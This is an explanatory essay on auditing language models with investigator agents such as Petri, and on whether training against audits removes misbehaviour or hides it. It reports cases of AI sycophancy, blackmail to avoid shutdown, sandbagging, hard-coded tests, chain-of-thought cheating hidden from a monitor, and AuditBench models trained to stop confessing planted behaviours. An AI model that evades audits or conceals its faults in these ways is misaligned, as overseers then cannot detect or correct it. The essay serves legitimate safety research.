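# Training language models against investigator agents: when it is safe and when it weakens the audit

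## What an investigator agent does and how its findings reach training

An investigator agent is a language model, equipped with tools, that searches for unwanted behaviour in another language model, the target. It questions the target, forms hypotheses about how the target misbehaves, and tests them in further conversation. A judge, another language model, then reads the transcripts and scores the target's conduct. An audit is a full run of the investigator and judge over many scenarios, ending in scores or findings.

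AI companies adopted investigator agents because a large model can go wrong in more ways than human testers can write tests for, and checking the results by hand means reading hundreds or thousands of long transcripts. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* reports that the company has used an auditing tool called Petri on every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

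Developers also want to fix the problems an audit finds, mostly by training the model further. This training may remove the behaviour, or it may change only how the model acts in conversations like the audit's and leave the behaviour in place elsewhere. In the second case, a clean result on the next audit is weaker evidence than it would have been before the training. The outcome depends largely on how the findings get from the audit into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

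### Post-training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with particular manners and limits. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Preference training makes the model more likely to give the kind of response that people, or a model standing in for them, chose out of two or more. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and makes the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards more likely. Developers often combine these methods, for instance by training a preference model on human comparisons and using its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

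### One audit, step by step

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. It transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri's documentation calls the investigator the "auditor", but the division of labour is the same as described above.

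A developer who wants to know whether a model flatters its users, which researchers call sycophancy, begins by writing a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario in ordinary English. For example, it might tell the investigator to play a retired teacher who has written a weak book of poems and is about to spend his savings on printing five thousand copies, and to find out whether the target stays honest about the poems when he is enthusiastic about them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the technical report on the first version, warns that vague instructions produce unrealistic scenes, because models at the time were poor at inventing scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that a person had supplied.

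The investigator plans the scene, writes the target's system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation), and declares whatever tools the story needs. Here that might be a file reader for opening the manuscript. The manuscript doesn't exist, so when the target calls the tool, the investigator makes up the poems and returns them as the tool's output. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the target receives only the system message, the conversation and the tools, and cannot see the seed instruction or the investigator's plan.

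The target reads the poems and replies that the rhymes are forced and the print run is far too large. The teacher answers that his late wife loved them, and the target finds more to admire. By the fifth exchange it is calling the book ready for the printer and comparing paper stocks. Real audits have found the same gradual shift, which a test with only one question and one answer would miss. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes models that at first pushed back against a simulated user's apparently delusional beliefs and suggested seeking help, then became encouraging a few turns later when the user ignored the suggestion.

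The investigator can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The target keeps no trace of what followed, but the investigator remembers it. The investigator can therefore return to the target's first honest review and have the teacher insist that the poems are good, this time without mentioning the late wife. If the target now holds to its criticism, the flattery depends on the emotional appeal, which is a far more useful finding than "sycophantic" alone. Early versions of Petri made little use of rollback. When a target refused something, the investigator kept asking in similar ways or pressed harder, and usually met more refusals. Anthropic then rewrote the investigator's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks.

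When the investigator ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, the judge receives the whole transcript with the abandoned branches marked. It first quotes the important passages, then writes its summary. Anthropic adopted this order because it made the judge much less likely to invent details. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, 36 of them in the first release, with a written justification. The poetry audit might earn a 7 for sycophancy, with references to the messages where the target changed its opinion, and a 1 for signs that the target recognised a test. Some dimensions grade the audit itself, such as whether the investigator set up a valid scenario, and Meridian Labs advises users to look at those scores before trusting the rest.

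A single transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, so audits use many. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as investigator and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target. Bowman and colleagues averaged their scores over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The informative result is the difference between two models that went through the same scenarios. The averages themselves do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in the world, because the choice of seeds is fairly arbitrary and many seeds do not try to provoke the behaviour that a given dimension measures.

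The judge also makes mistakes, which matter more once anyone trains on its scores. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. As a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low. GPT-5 judged OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did. Anthropic cautions that its judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless conduct, and recommends that people read a sample of the transcripts. The scenes are sometimes so implausible that a target can recognise them as tests, a weakness that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) set out to reduce.

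### What the agents of 2025 found and missed

To measure how much an audit misses, researchers need to know the model's faults in advance. They therefore plant unwanted behaviours in a model and count how many the investigator finds. In July 2025 Anthropic published results from such tests for three agents.

The most ambitious agent had to work out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes how teams of human researchers had earlier attempted the same task. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. In one run it hypothesized that the target recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this. Under realistic conditions it succeeded 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixation on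 early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

A narrower agent received a description of one behaviour and had to build a test that would distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. The remaining agent, the closest in design to Petri, held hundreds of probing conversations without any hint of what to look for and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

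VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the test-building agent struggled with self-promotion, research sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work on research tasks) and hard-coding test cases (writing code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem). The probing agent struggled with the same behaviours. They are harder to see in a transcript than flattery, because deliberately poor research looks much like honest poor research, and hard-coding appears only if the investigator sets a programming task difficult enough to elicit it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the work, adds that when Anthropic ran the goal-hunting agent on its production models, the agent found harmful content but missed subtler conduct such as blackmail.

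Seven out of ten is a rough first estimate of the audit's sensitivity, the share of misbehaving models that it flags, because it rests on only ten cases. Anthropic planted these behaviours through the targets' system prompts, so the models were following instructions, which may have been easier to bring out than habits rooted in their weights. According to Boyer, the agent sometimes exposed a behaviour through those instructions. The result also depended on a person sorting through the many suspicious transcripts that the agent produced. In the hidden-goal game, Anthropic had developed its agent on the same target that it used for the final test, which may have inflated the 13% and 42% results.

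Later work has given better results under some conditions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an investigator agent audited five models, identifying all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagging neither of the two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what it did. Models that do not confess to their planted behaviour when asked, such as the 56 released with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), are a harder test.

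### Four routes from the audit into the model

A developer can act on an audit's findings in several ways, which differ in how much they optimize the model against the audit.

The gentlest way to use the findings is for a person to read the transcripts, work out why the model behaves as it does, and fix the cause. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the company's published account of the model's testing. Versions of the model complied with system prompts that asked for plainly harmful behaviour, and even placed orders for fentanyl on a simulated dark web. When staff investigated, they found that they had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not believe this explained everything, and the fix took several kinds of change.

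*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also diagnoses a failure, asking why Claude 4 models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was plain chat, while in the scenario the model acted on its own with tools. Adding tool definitions to the existing safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were not needed for the task. In this kind of repair, developers use the audit to find the problem but do not use its verdict in training. Some pressure to score well on the audit returns if they try one repair after another and stop at the first that lowers the misbehaviour score.

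More directly, the developer can take conversations in which the target did badly, replace its responses with good ones, and fine-tune the model on the result. In the poetry case, the model would train on a version of the fifth exchange in which it still says, kindly, that the rhymes are forced. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated a broader form of this. The system starts from a single failure found by an auditing tool, works out what other requests might provoke the same fault, generates examples of them along with harmless look-alikes, and fine-tunes the target on a mixture. On a sycophancy benchmark that the system had not generated, the score of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, fell from 68% to 42% (lower is better).

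Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method: they collected the prompts that drew the worst responses, rewrote those responses and trained on them. Against queries that combine several tricks for getting past a model's refusals, this left failure rates of 19% on one test set and 12.7% on another, well above the 5% they were aiming for. Both methods train the target on examples of good conduct derived from an audit's findings. The judge's score helps determine what goes into the training data, but the target is trained to imitate the rewritten responses, not to optimise the score.

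Using the score as a reward removes that distance. The investigator plays the teacher, the target answers, and the judge returns a 7 for sycophancy. Over thousands of conversations, reinforcement learning makes responses that score 7 less likely and responses that score 2 more likely. Training reinforces whatever lowers the score. A frank opinion of the poems lowers it, but so might a cool review followed by cheerful help with the print order, if the judge checks for praise and not for assistance. The target can learn to rely on any consistent error the judge makes. Some researchers also retrain the investigator by reinforcement learning, so that it keeps up with the changing target.

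The last route uses the audit score to choose between models, not to train them. A developer produces several versions of a model, perhaps with different data, audits each one and keeps the version with the best result. Kutasov and colleagues worked partly in this way, training many variants of a model on different datasets and comparing their rates of misbehaviour. Because the verdicts don't update the weights, the pressure on the audit comes only from the choice and grows with the number of versions compared. With four versions, there are few chances for one that merely looks clean to appear and be chosen. A developer is likely to mix these routes, for example by fine-tuning on rewritten transcripts and then choosing among the resulting models by audit score.

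### Two outcomes behind the same score

After any of this, the developer audits the model again. A better score can mean that the behaviour is gone, or it can mean concealment, in which the behaviour remains but the audit no longer flags it. "Concealment" here describes the result and does not imply that the model intended to hide anything.

An audit's score can fall because the target misbehaves less or because the audit misses more, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose the target flatters in 20% of conversations and the audit catches 80% of those cases. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 16% of conversations. After training, it flags 4%. The target may now flatter in only 5% of conversations, with the audit still catching 80% of those cases. Or the target could still flatter in 20% of conversations, with the audit now catching only 20% of those cases. Any other pair of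 rates that multiplies to 4% would give the same score.

An audit can stop detecting a behaviour that the model still has. The model may still flatter in audited conversations, but in a form that the judge does not penalise. Or it may stop flattering only in conversations that resemble the audit, without trying to hide anything, because what it learned did not generalise beyond them.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenes resembling their tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on automated audits they had held out. They built thousands of such scenes, in which a model with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts that showed the assistant declining. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3%. They report similar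 effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenes. They call such training risky because it removes a means of detecting misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

The tests in that experiment were fixed scenarios rather than an investigator's open-ended conversations, so it does not measure what happens when a judge's score is the reward. It does show that a model can get a nearly perfect result on a check that resembles its training while its result on a separate check barely changes. The separate check was itself an automated audit, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations, including Petri, as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Even so, without it Kutasov and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt the fall from 22% to 3% on the first check.

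## Why selecting models with an audit differs from training them on it

A developer can use an audit score as a reward during training or to choose among finished models. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that selection is quite different from training, rather than a milder form of it, although both leave the developer with a model that scores better. His argument is a calculation that can be checked by hand, and it bears on a wider dispute over whether developers should ever train on the tools they use to catch misbehaviour.

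### MacDermott's calculation

Here, a model is aligned if it really behaves as its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise. MacDermott imagines a team with a long list of ideas for training a model. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the team trains 100 models, each from a different idea. Ten are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and nine from each group pass the test, so half of the 18 models that pass are aligned. If the team trains one model at a time and keeps the first that passes, it has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one and will need between five and six training runs on average.

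Now suppose the team trains the models on the test, penalising them whenever they fail. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned but passes. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty, and the shortest way to reduce it is to move to that nearby model. All 100 models now pass, but still only ten are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test.

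He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it almost certainly speaks French. Bob uses the same test, but he announces the prize and the sentence on a poster, so people can prepare. The first passer-by asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money.

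The 50% is better supported than the 10% because it follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if one accepts the assumptions. The 10% is a judgement about what training would do, and MacDermott grants that nobody can be sure how a new penalty changes the course of training. The 10% depends almost entirely on the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. In the poetry audit, evasion would be easy if the judge checked only for praise. Where honest criticism is as easy to learn as a disguise, the calculation gives no reason to expect the disguise.

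MacDermott also concedes that his numbers may be generous. If 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass an audit as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. If the errors of different audits were independent, passing seven such audits would raise the chance from 1% to 56%. Real audits are unlikely to have such independent errors, since two audits that use the same judge will tend to miss the same things.

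The training ideas may not be independent either. They come from the same research community and rely on much the same data and methods, so perhaps most of them work or almost none do. Each failure then makes it less likely that the remaining ideas work. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes MacDermott's test, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A team that reports only the final, passing model therefore omits the earlier failures, which are the most informative part of the record.

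### When training on the test can be the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott disputes the conclusion that developers should always keep a good test out of training. It starts from the same rule in odds form. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of an aligned model's chance of passing to a misaligned model's. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and aligned models are nine times as likely to pass, so a passing model has even odds of being aligned.

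Training on the test usually makes passing less informative. In the worst ordinary case, every model passes and the result provides no information. But training may also raise the share of models that are aligned. In MacDermott's example, a team that made the test completely uninformative would still be better off if training raised that share above 50%. That is a large effect to expect from one penalty, though a smaller one could be enough if the test remained partly informative.

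The effect of the penalty depends largely on when it applies. The reply suggests that a weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so pressure to pass the test changes its values while they can still change. A capable model late in training may be able to fake it easily. The distance between two sets of weights is not enough to predict which one training will produce, because the rest of the training process may already favour one so strongly that a small extra penalty will not reverse the outcome.

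Selection also works only if the developer can afford to throw models away, and the reply considers a case where each training run costs $10 billion. A company that can afford only one run will probably release the model whether or not it passes, so it has more reason to focus on making that model good. For a company that can afford several runs, the reply recommends using the test on throwaway models to find out which training ideas are bad, then dropping those ideas. If the company kept drawing from the same list of ideas, it would waste what it had learned from the failures.

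Some tests do harm whether a developer trains on them or selects models with them. For example, a developer might reward a model for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with a few small faults will confess to them, while a misaligned model can deny everything. The misaligned model is then more likely to pass, so selecting with the test is worse than choosing a model at random.

### What a clean audit is worth

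The same arithmetic shows how much a developer should trust a clean result, meaning an audit that flags nothing. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model is as likely to be aligned as misaligned before the audit. The audit has a sensitivity of 80% and falsely flags 5% of aligned models. The table compares 1,000 such models with two groups of 1,000 models that have been through training. In the first group, training has cut the audit's sensitivity to 20% and changed nothing else. In the second, it has cut sensitivity to 20% and also raised the share of aligned models to 80%.

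| | No training on the audit | Training only weakens the audit | Training weakens the audit and improves the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Misaligned models | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Misaligned models that the audit flags | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Misaligned models with a clean result | 100 | 400 | 160 |
| Aligned models with a clean result | 475 | 475 | 760 |
| All clean results | 575 | 875 | 920 |
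| Chance that a clean model is aligned | 83% | 54% | 83% |
| Chance that a flagged model is misaligned | 94% | 80% | 50% |

Without training on the audit, a clean result raises the developer's confidence from 50% to 83%. When training has only weakened the audit, a clean result raises it to just 54%, which hardly justifies running the audit. But the number of clean results rises from 575 to 875, which the developer may mistake for a great success. If the models had really improved, the number would have been 920. With only a handful of models to audit, nobody could tell those two outcomes apart.

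When training has also improved the models, a clean result again means an 83% chance that the model is aligned, and there are 300 fewer misaligned models, which is a real gain. But the audit now misses four in five of the remaining misaligned models, up from one in five, and the developer has fewer failures to study for the next repair. Half of the flags are now false alarms, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged models may stop looking carefully.

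A developer therefore cannot interpret a clean audit without some idea of how sensitive the audit currently is. Developers can estimate this by planting behaviours in test models and checking how often the audit finds them. But if the test models were never trained against the audit, the estimate may not hold for a model that was.

Selecting models with an audit does not damage the audit as training on it can, but a developer can count a pass as evidence only once. If the developer keeps only models that pass, the released model is already known to have passed, so announcing this does not raise the 83%.

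### Why repeated selection is also optimisation

MacDermott's hypothetical team keeps the first model that reaches a fixed score. He admits that developers rarely work so simply, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. He still thinks this is much closer to random search than to training. He points out that machine-learning researchers routinely choose between models by their scores on a validation set (data kept out of training), and that this causes far fewer problems than training on that data would.

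The danger grows with the number of attempts. Suppose every idea on the list produces a misaligned model, and each of these models has a 10% chance of passing the audit. If a team tries ten models, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, and with 22 it reaches 90%. A team that keeps trying will eventually get a clean audit, even though none of its models is aligned.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Rohan Subramani's *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes Beren Millidge, who proposes treating repeated changes to a model the same way. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. A team that tries 20 models and accepts a 10% risk of any false pass would need a test that each misaligned model has only a 0.5% chance of passing. Few audits could be that strict without also failing most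 aligned models. Millidge's other suggestions are more practical. A team could examine a model more closely the more rounds of fine-tuning it has gone through, or hold back some checks entirely and stop the whole process if one of them reveals a problem.

A false pass can come from luck or from a real gap in the audit. If a model passed because the investigator asked the wrong questions, a second audit with new conversations will probably catch it. But a model that misbehaves in a way the judge does not recognise will keep passing. Suppose one candidate in 100 is like this. A team choosing among four candidates has about a 4% chance that at least one of them is such a model, and with 200 candidates the chance is 87%. If the team then picks the candidate with the highest score, the evasive model may well beat an aligned one that has picked up a few false alarms.

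Selection still puts far less pressure on the audit than reward training does. Choosing one model out of 16 conveys at most four bits of information, while reinforcement learning uses a score from each of thousands of conversations and adjusts the weights after every batch. The gap narrows if a team makes each new candidate by slightly changing the last winner, because hundreds of such rounds slowly do much of what training does.

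### A rule for deciding when to train

The online essay *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a rule for deciding whether to train against a detector of scheming models, which pursue their own aims and deliberately hide this from their developers. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the detector catches at least some of the time, and strong schemers that evade it.

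The essay's example begins with several checkpoints, versions of a model saved from similar training runs. The detector flags 60% of them as weak schemers. Nobody can observe how many of the rest are strong schemers, so the essay assumes they make up 10% of the total, which leaves 30% aligned. If training against the detector eliminates the weak schemers and favours neither of the other groups, aligned models and strong schemers keep their ratio of three to one. The chance of an aligned model then rises from 30% to 75%, and that of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%. On these assumptions, the essay concludes that someone worried about catastrophe should almost never train against such a detector.

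Training might do better than that, because a model that learns not to scheme where the detector can catch it may also stop scheming elsewhere. The essay measures this effect with a generalisation coefficient, R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. If training raises the ratio from 3:1 to 9:1, R is 3.

Write A, W and S for the original shares of aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. After training, only aligned models and strong schemers remain, in the proportion R × A to S. The share of strong schemers is therefore S / (R × A + S), which is no larger than S only if R × A + S is at least 1. Since A, W and S add up to 1, the condition becomes

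R ≥ 1 + W / A.

In the example this is 1 + 0.6 / 0.3, or 3. The essay finds little evidence that training generalises that well, and advises against such training.

Surprisingly, under this rule, having many examples of misbehaviour can make it less safe to train the misbehaviour away, because the required R rises with the share of models that the detector catches. If the detector flags 10% of checkpoints and 80% of all checkpoints are aligned, R need only be 1.125. If it flags 80% and 10% are aligned, R must be 9. Widespread scheming means that many models could turn into strong schemers under pressure, though according to the essay, many examples from a single checkpoint are less worrying than the same number spread across many checkpoints.

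Clymer (2025) gives some reason to hope for a high R. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, he hypothesizes that propensities change faster than capabilities. If he is right, training should usually change what a model tends to do faster than it teaches the model how to misbehave undetected. The document is a proposal for experiments, which he wrote because he thought earlier ones had not been careful enough.

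### How far the rule can be trusted

The condition on R is stricter than it looks. If the original strong schemers stay as they are, R reaches 3 in the example only if every weak schemer becomes aligned. Suppose 55 of the 60 percentage points of weak schemers become aligned and the other five become strong schemers. The share of aligned models rises from 30% to 85%, but the training fails the test because the share of strong schemers rises from 10% to 15%.

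Whether that trade-off is bad depends on how dangerous a weak schemer is. The rule counts only strong schemers, which makes sense if the developer stops weak ones before they do damage. If some get through, they must count too. On the numbers just given, training reduces the total harm whenever a weak schemer is at least one-twelfth as dangerous as a strong one. The essay recognises that if, for example, a company is about to hand important work over to AI systems with little supervision, even weak schemers could be catastrophic, and removing as many as possible may be worth the risk.

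The same issue affects selection. A comment on the essay notes that a developer who discards every model the detector catches and trains a new one gets the result of the simple case, in which R is 1. Among the models that survive, 25% are strong schemers. Selection has made things worse by the essay's criterion, but by MacDermott's it has raised the chance of alignment from 30% to 75%. The two criteria disagree on the same numbers because MacDermott counts all misaligned models alike, while the essay is concerned with those that nobody can catch. If training worked as MacDermott's pessimistic view describes, the result would be worse still. Every weak schemer would become a strong one, so 70% of models would be strong schemers and R would be one-seventh.

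The 10% share of strong schemers is a guess. If the true share were 30%, only 10% of the checkpoints would be aligned, and the required R would rise from 3 to 7. The boundary between weak and strong schemers is also blurred, because it depends partly on how hard the detector's operators look and partly on luck.

A developer also cannot use the detector to measure R, because after training against it the detector no longer distinguishes aligned models from strong schemers. The essay suggests training against some detectors and measuring the result with others whose errors are unrelated. A critic in the comments replies that researchers do not yet have enough unrelated detectors, that training against a detector makes it useless for measurement, and that companies have an incentive to claim success when nobody can easily prove them wrong. The essay concedes that it replaces a "vibe-check" about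 whether to train with one about how well the training will generalise.

These objections matter most where a single undetected failure would be disastrous. The discussion also includes an argument for training against faults that occur often and do little harm each time, such as deliberately poor work. Developers learn little from seeing the same fault again, and fixing it lets them rely on the model for more, including safety research. Flattery seems to belong in this group. The essay also covers only the choice between training on the incriminating examples and leaving the model alone. Its advice is to look for the cause and repair the training process first, as Anthropic did when it found the missing dataset.

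### The dispute over training on detectors

Some writers would rule out training on detectors altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument in a 2022 essay that Subramani quotes. He wrote that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts favours better thoughts but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect, and so "optimizes against interpretability".

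Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this into a rule. He argues that developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced the output or on what a technique for studying that method reveals, because they will need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. He cites an experiment in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a detector that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning.

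Mowshowitz's rule permits training on outputs, and an investigator agent mostly examines what the target says and does in conversation. But his reason for the rule, that developers should not ruin their means of discovering misbehaviour, applies to an audit just as much as to a tool that reads a model's thoughts. John Wentworth, another critic Subramani discusses, extends the objection to outputs. He argues that rewarding answers that look good to a judge solves some problems but makes the rest harder to see, and for that reason he would abandon the standard method of training on human preferences.

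AI companies have not gone that far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends only that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that banning even research on such training is a mistake. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training uses proxies. Developers cannot reward good behaviour directly, so they reward something they can measure, such as a judge's approval, and hope that it correlates with good behaviour. Researchers conventionally consider it acceptable to train on a model's behaviour but dangerous to train on its chain of thought. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internal activations. He thinks researchers should find out by experiment how much damage the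 training does.

He also explains why the damage might be small. Training tends to find the easiest way to increase reward. If a model can do well at its task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be extremely robust. If the model can also behave well without losing much reward, the detector need only be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. A target that reviews bad poems honestly loses almost no reward, so an audit for flattery may still work fairly well after training. An audit for cheating on difficult programming tasks may work less well, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task and lose the reward.

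Nanda does not claim to know that training on internal activations would make the most advanced models safer. He worries more about using it to remove deception than to improve a model's coding style, because removing deception this way might make it harder for researchers to detect deception in general. He adds that interpretability tools have not yet been shown to work as a final test of a model, so less would be lost by spoiling one. This last point does not apply well to investigator agents, because developers already rely on them.

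Bronson Schoen answered him in the comments. He wrote that the objection depends on having a held-out detector, one that played no part in training, and not on treating internal activations as special. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look further back, at the chain of thought and then at the activations that produced it. If the developer trains directly on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the obvious possibility is that the activations now disguise the problem, and the developer has nothing further back to examine.

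The invented models in the table show how such a check helps. Suppose that a held-out check has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and that training on the audit changes neither. Before training, the check flags 425 of the 1,000 models. If training has only weakened the audit, the check still flags 425. If the models have also improved, it flags 200. The held-out check therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though the audit gave almost the same number of clean results in each, 875 and 920. Kutasov and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison when they used held-out audits.

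Schoen also objected to where the burden of proof falls. He expects companies to use any helpful training method until somebody shows that it hides misbehaviour, but he thinks they should have to show beforehand that it does not. Nanda replied that "held out detector" is a broad term, since training may defeat a simple probe while a more complex one still works, or hide one concept and leave others readable. He also thought outside researchers could easily show that a method hides misbehaviour, though they would also have to show that it broke a useful tool. While Nanda does not really reject held-out checks, he doubts that training against one detector ruins all the others. Schoen wants evidence on that point before a company relies on it.

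Subramani, the founder of the AI safety research group Aether, takes a position between them. His "weak current guess" is that developers should train on some proxies, perhaps many, and keep others for evaluation. He thinks the detectors used in training should be strong and varied, so that another is likely to catch whatever evades one. The detectors kept for evaluation should fail in different ways from those used in training. He cites several experiments in which training against good detectors produced honest behaviour. He also prefers teaching the model a general principle to penalising each offence. He is more willing to train away careless work and cheating than scheming, and thinks a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

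At one point Subramani goes further and suggests that, with enough variety, it might be safe to train on every detector and hold none back. Readers objected that without a held-out check nobody could know whether this had worked. He replied that parents do not usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test how well their other lessons have carried over. He acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect, and it arguably favours his critics, because parents see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, and each of those is a held-out check.

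Another reader proposed an experiment to settle part of the argument. Researchers would take several models with planted behaviours and several methods of detecting those behaviours, and train the models against only one method. They would then measure how far the behaviours had declined and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting what remained.

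## Models trained to withstand an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues have already run part of that experiment. For AuditBench, they planted a behaviour in each of 56 models and trained all 56 to resist one method of detection, questioning a model until it confesses. They then measured how well an investigator agent could still find the behaviours. AuditBench shows that training can make a model conceal what it does, and what an auditor can still find afterwards. It cannot show how often ordinary safety training hides a fault instead of removing it, because they did not try to reduce the behaviours.

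### Planting the behaviours

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 behaviours. Some appear in almost any conversation, such as constant flattery, self-promotion, or steering the user towards an emotional attachment. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another argues against AI regulation when a specific bill comes up, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally. Another of the 14 behaviours is hard-coding test cases, which Anthropic's 2025 agents had struggled to find.

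Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, because they suspected the method would affect how easy a model is to audit. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had caught PRISM-4 behaving that way. At this stage the document-trained models had been trained only on descriptions of the behaviour, yet they showed it when they played PRISM-4.

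Many of the models then described their actual behaviour in reply to prompts that did not concern it, which Sheshadri and colleagues counted as a confession. They report that, on prompts kept out of training, document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time and transcript-trained models about 9% of the time. The 9% is more surprising because the transcripts show the behaviour without naming it.

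### Training the confessions away

To make the models harder to audit, the researchers had an automated questioner press them for confessions, then had another language model rewrite any confessions as replies that revealed nothing. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with KTO, a form of preference training, which rewarded the rewritten replies and penalised the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting hidden behaviours with the two ways of suppressing confessions gives AuditBench four groups of 14 models.

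All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, according to a judge that scored each model in 50 scenarios. Confessions fell in both halves, and further where the training penalised them. After training with the penalty, document-trained models confessed about 2% of the time and transcript-trained models about 1%. A developer who checked for the behaviour by asking the model about itself would have seen a drop from 51% to 2% and might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

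The imitation version closely resembles an ordinary repair with rewritten responses, except that the rewriting removed the admission and left the behaviour in place. The researchers also mixed in 1,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour so that each model would keep it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard the behaviours would have been to remove, but it does show that what a model says about itself can change almost completely while its behaviour continues.

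The penalised models' training data was also faulty at first. In an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, the reply marked as good was actually a user's message, so the models learned to write the user's next line as well as their own. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts sampled, almost all from penalised models. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The confession rates above probably date from before the correction, but the audit results below come from the corrected models.

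### How much harder the audit became

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most runs it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools.

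Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real audit, where nobody would know which of the ten was correct without more work, and where the target may have several faults or none.

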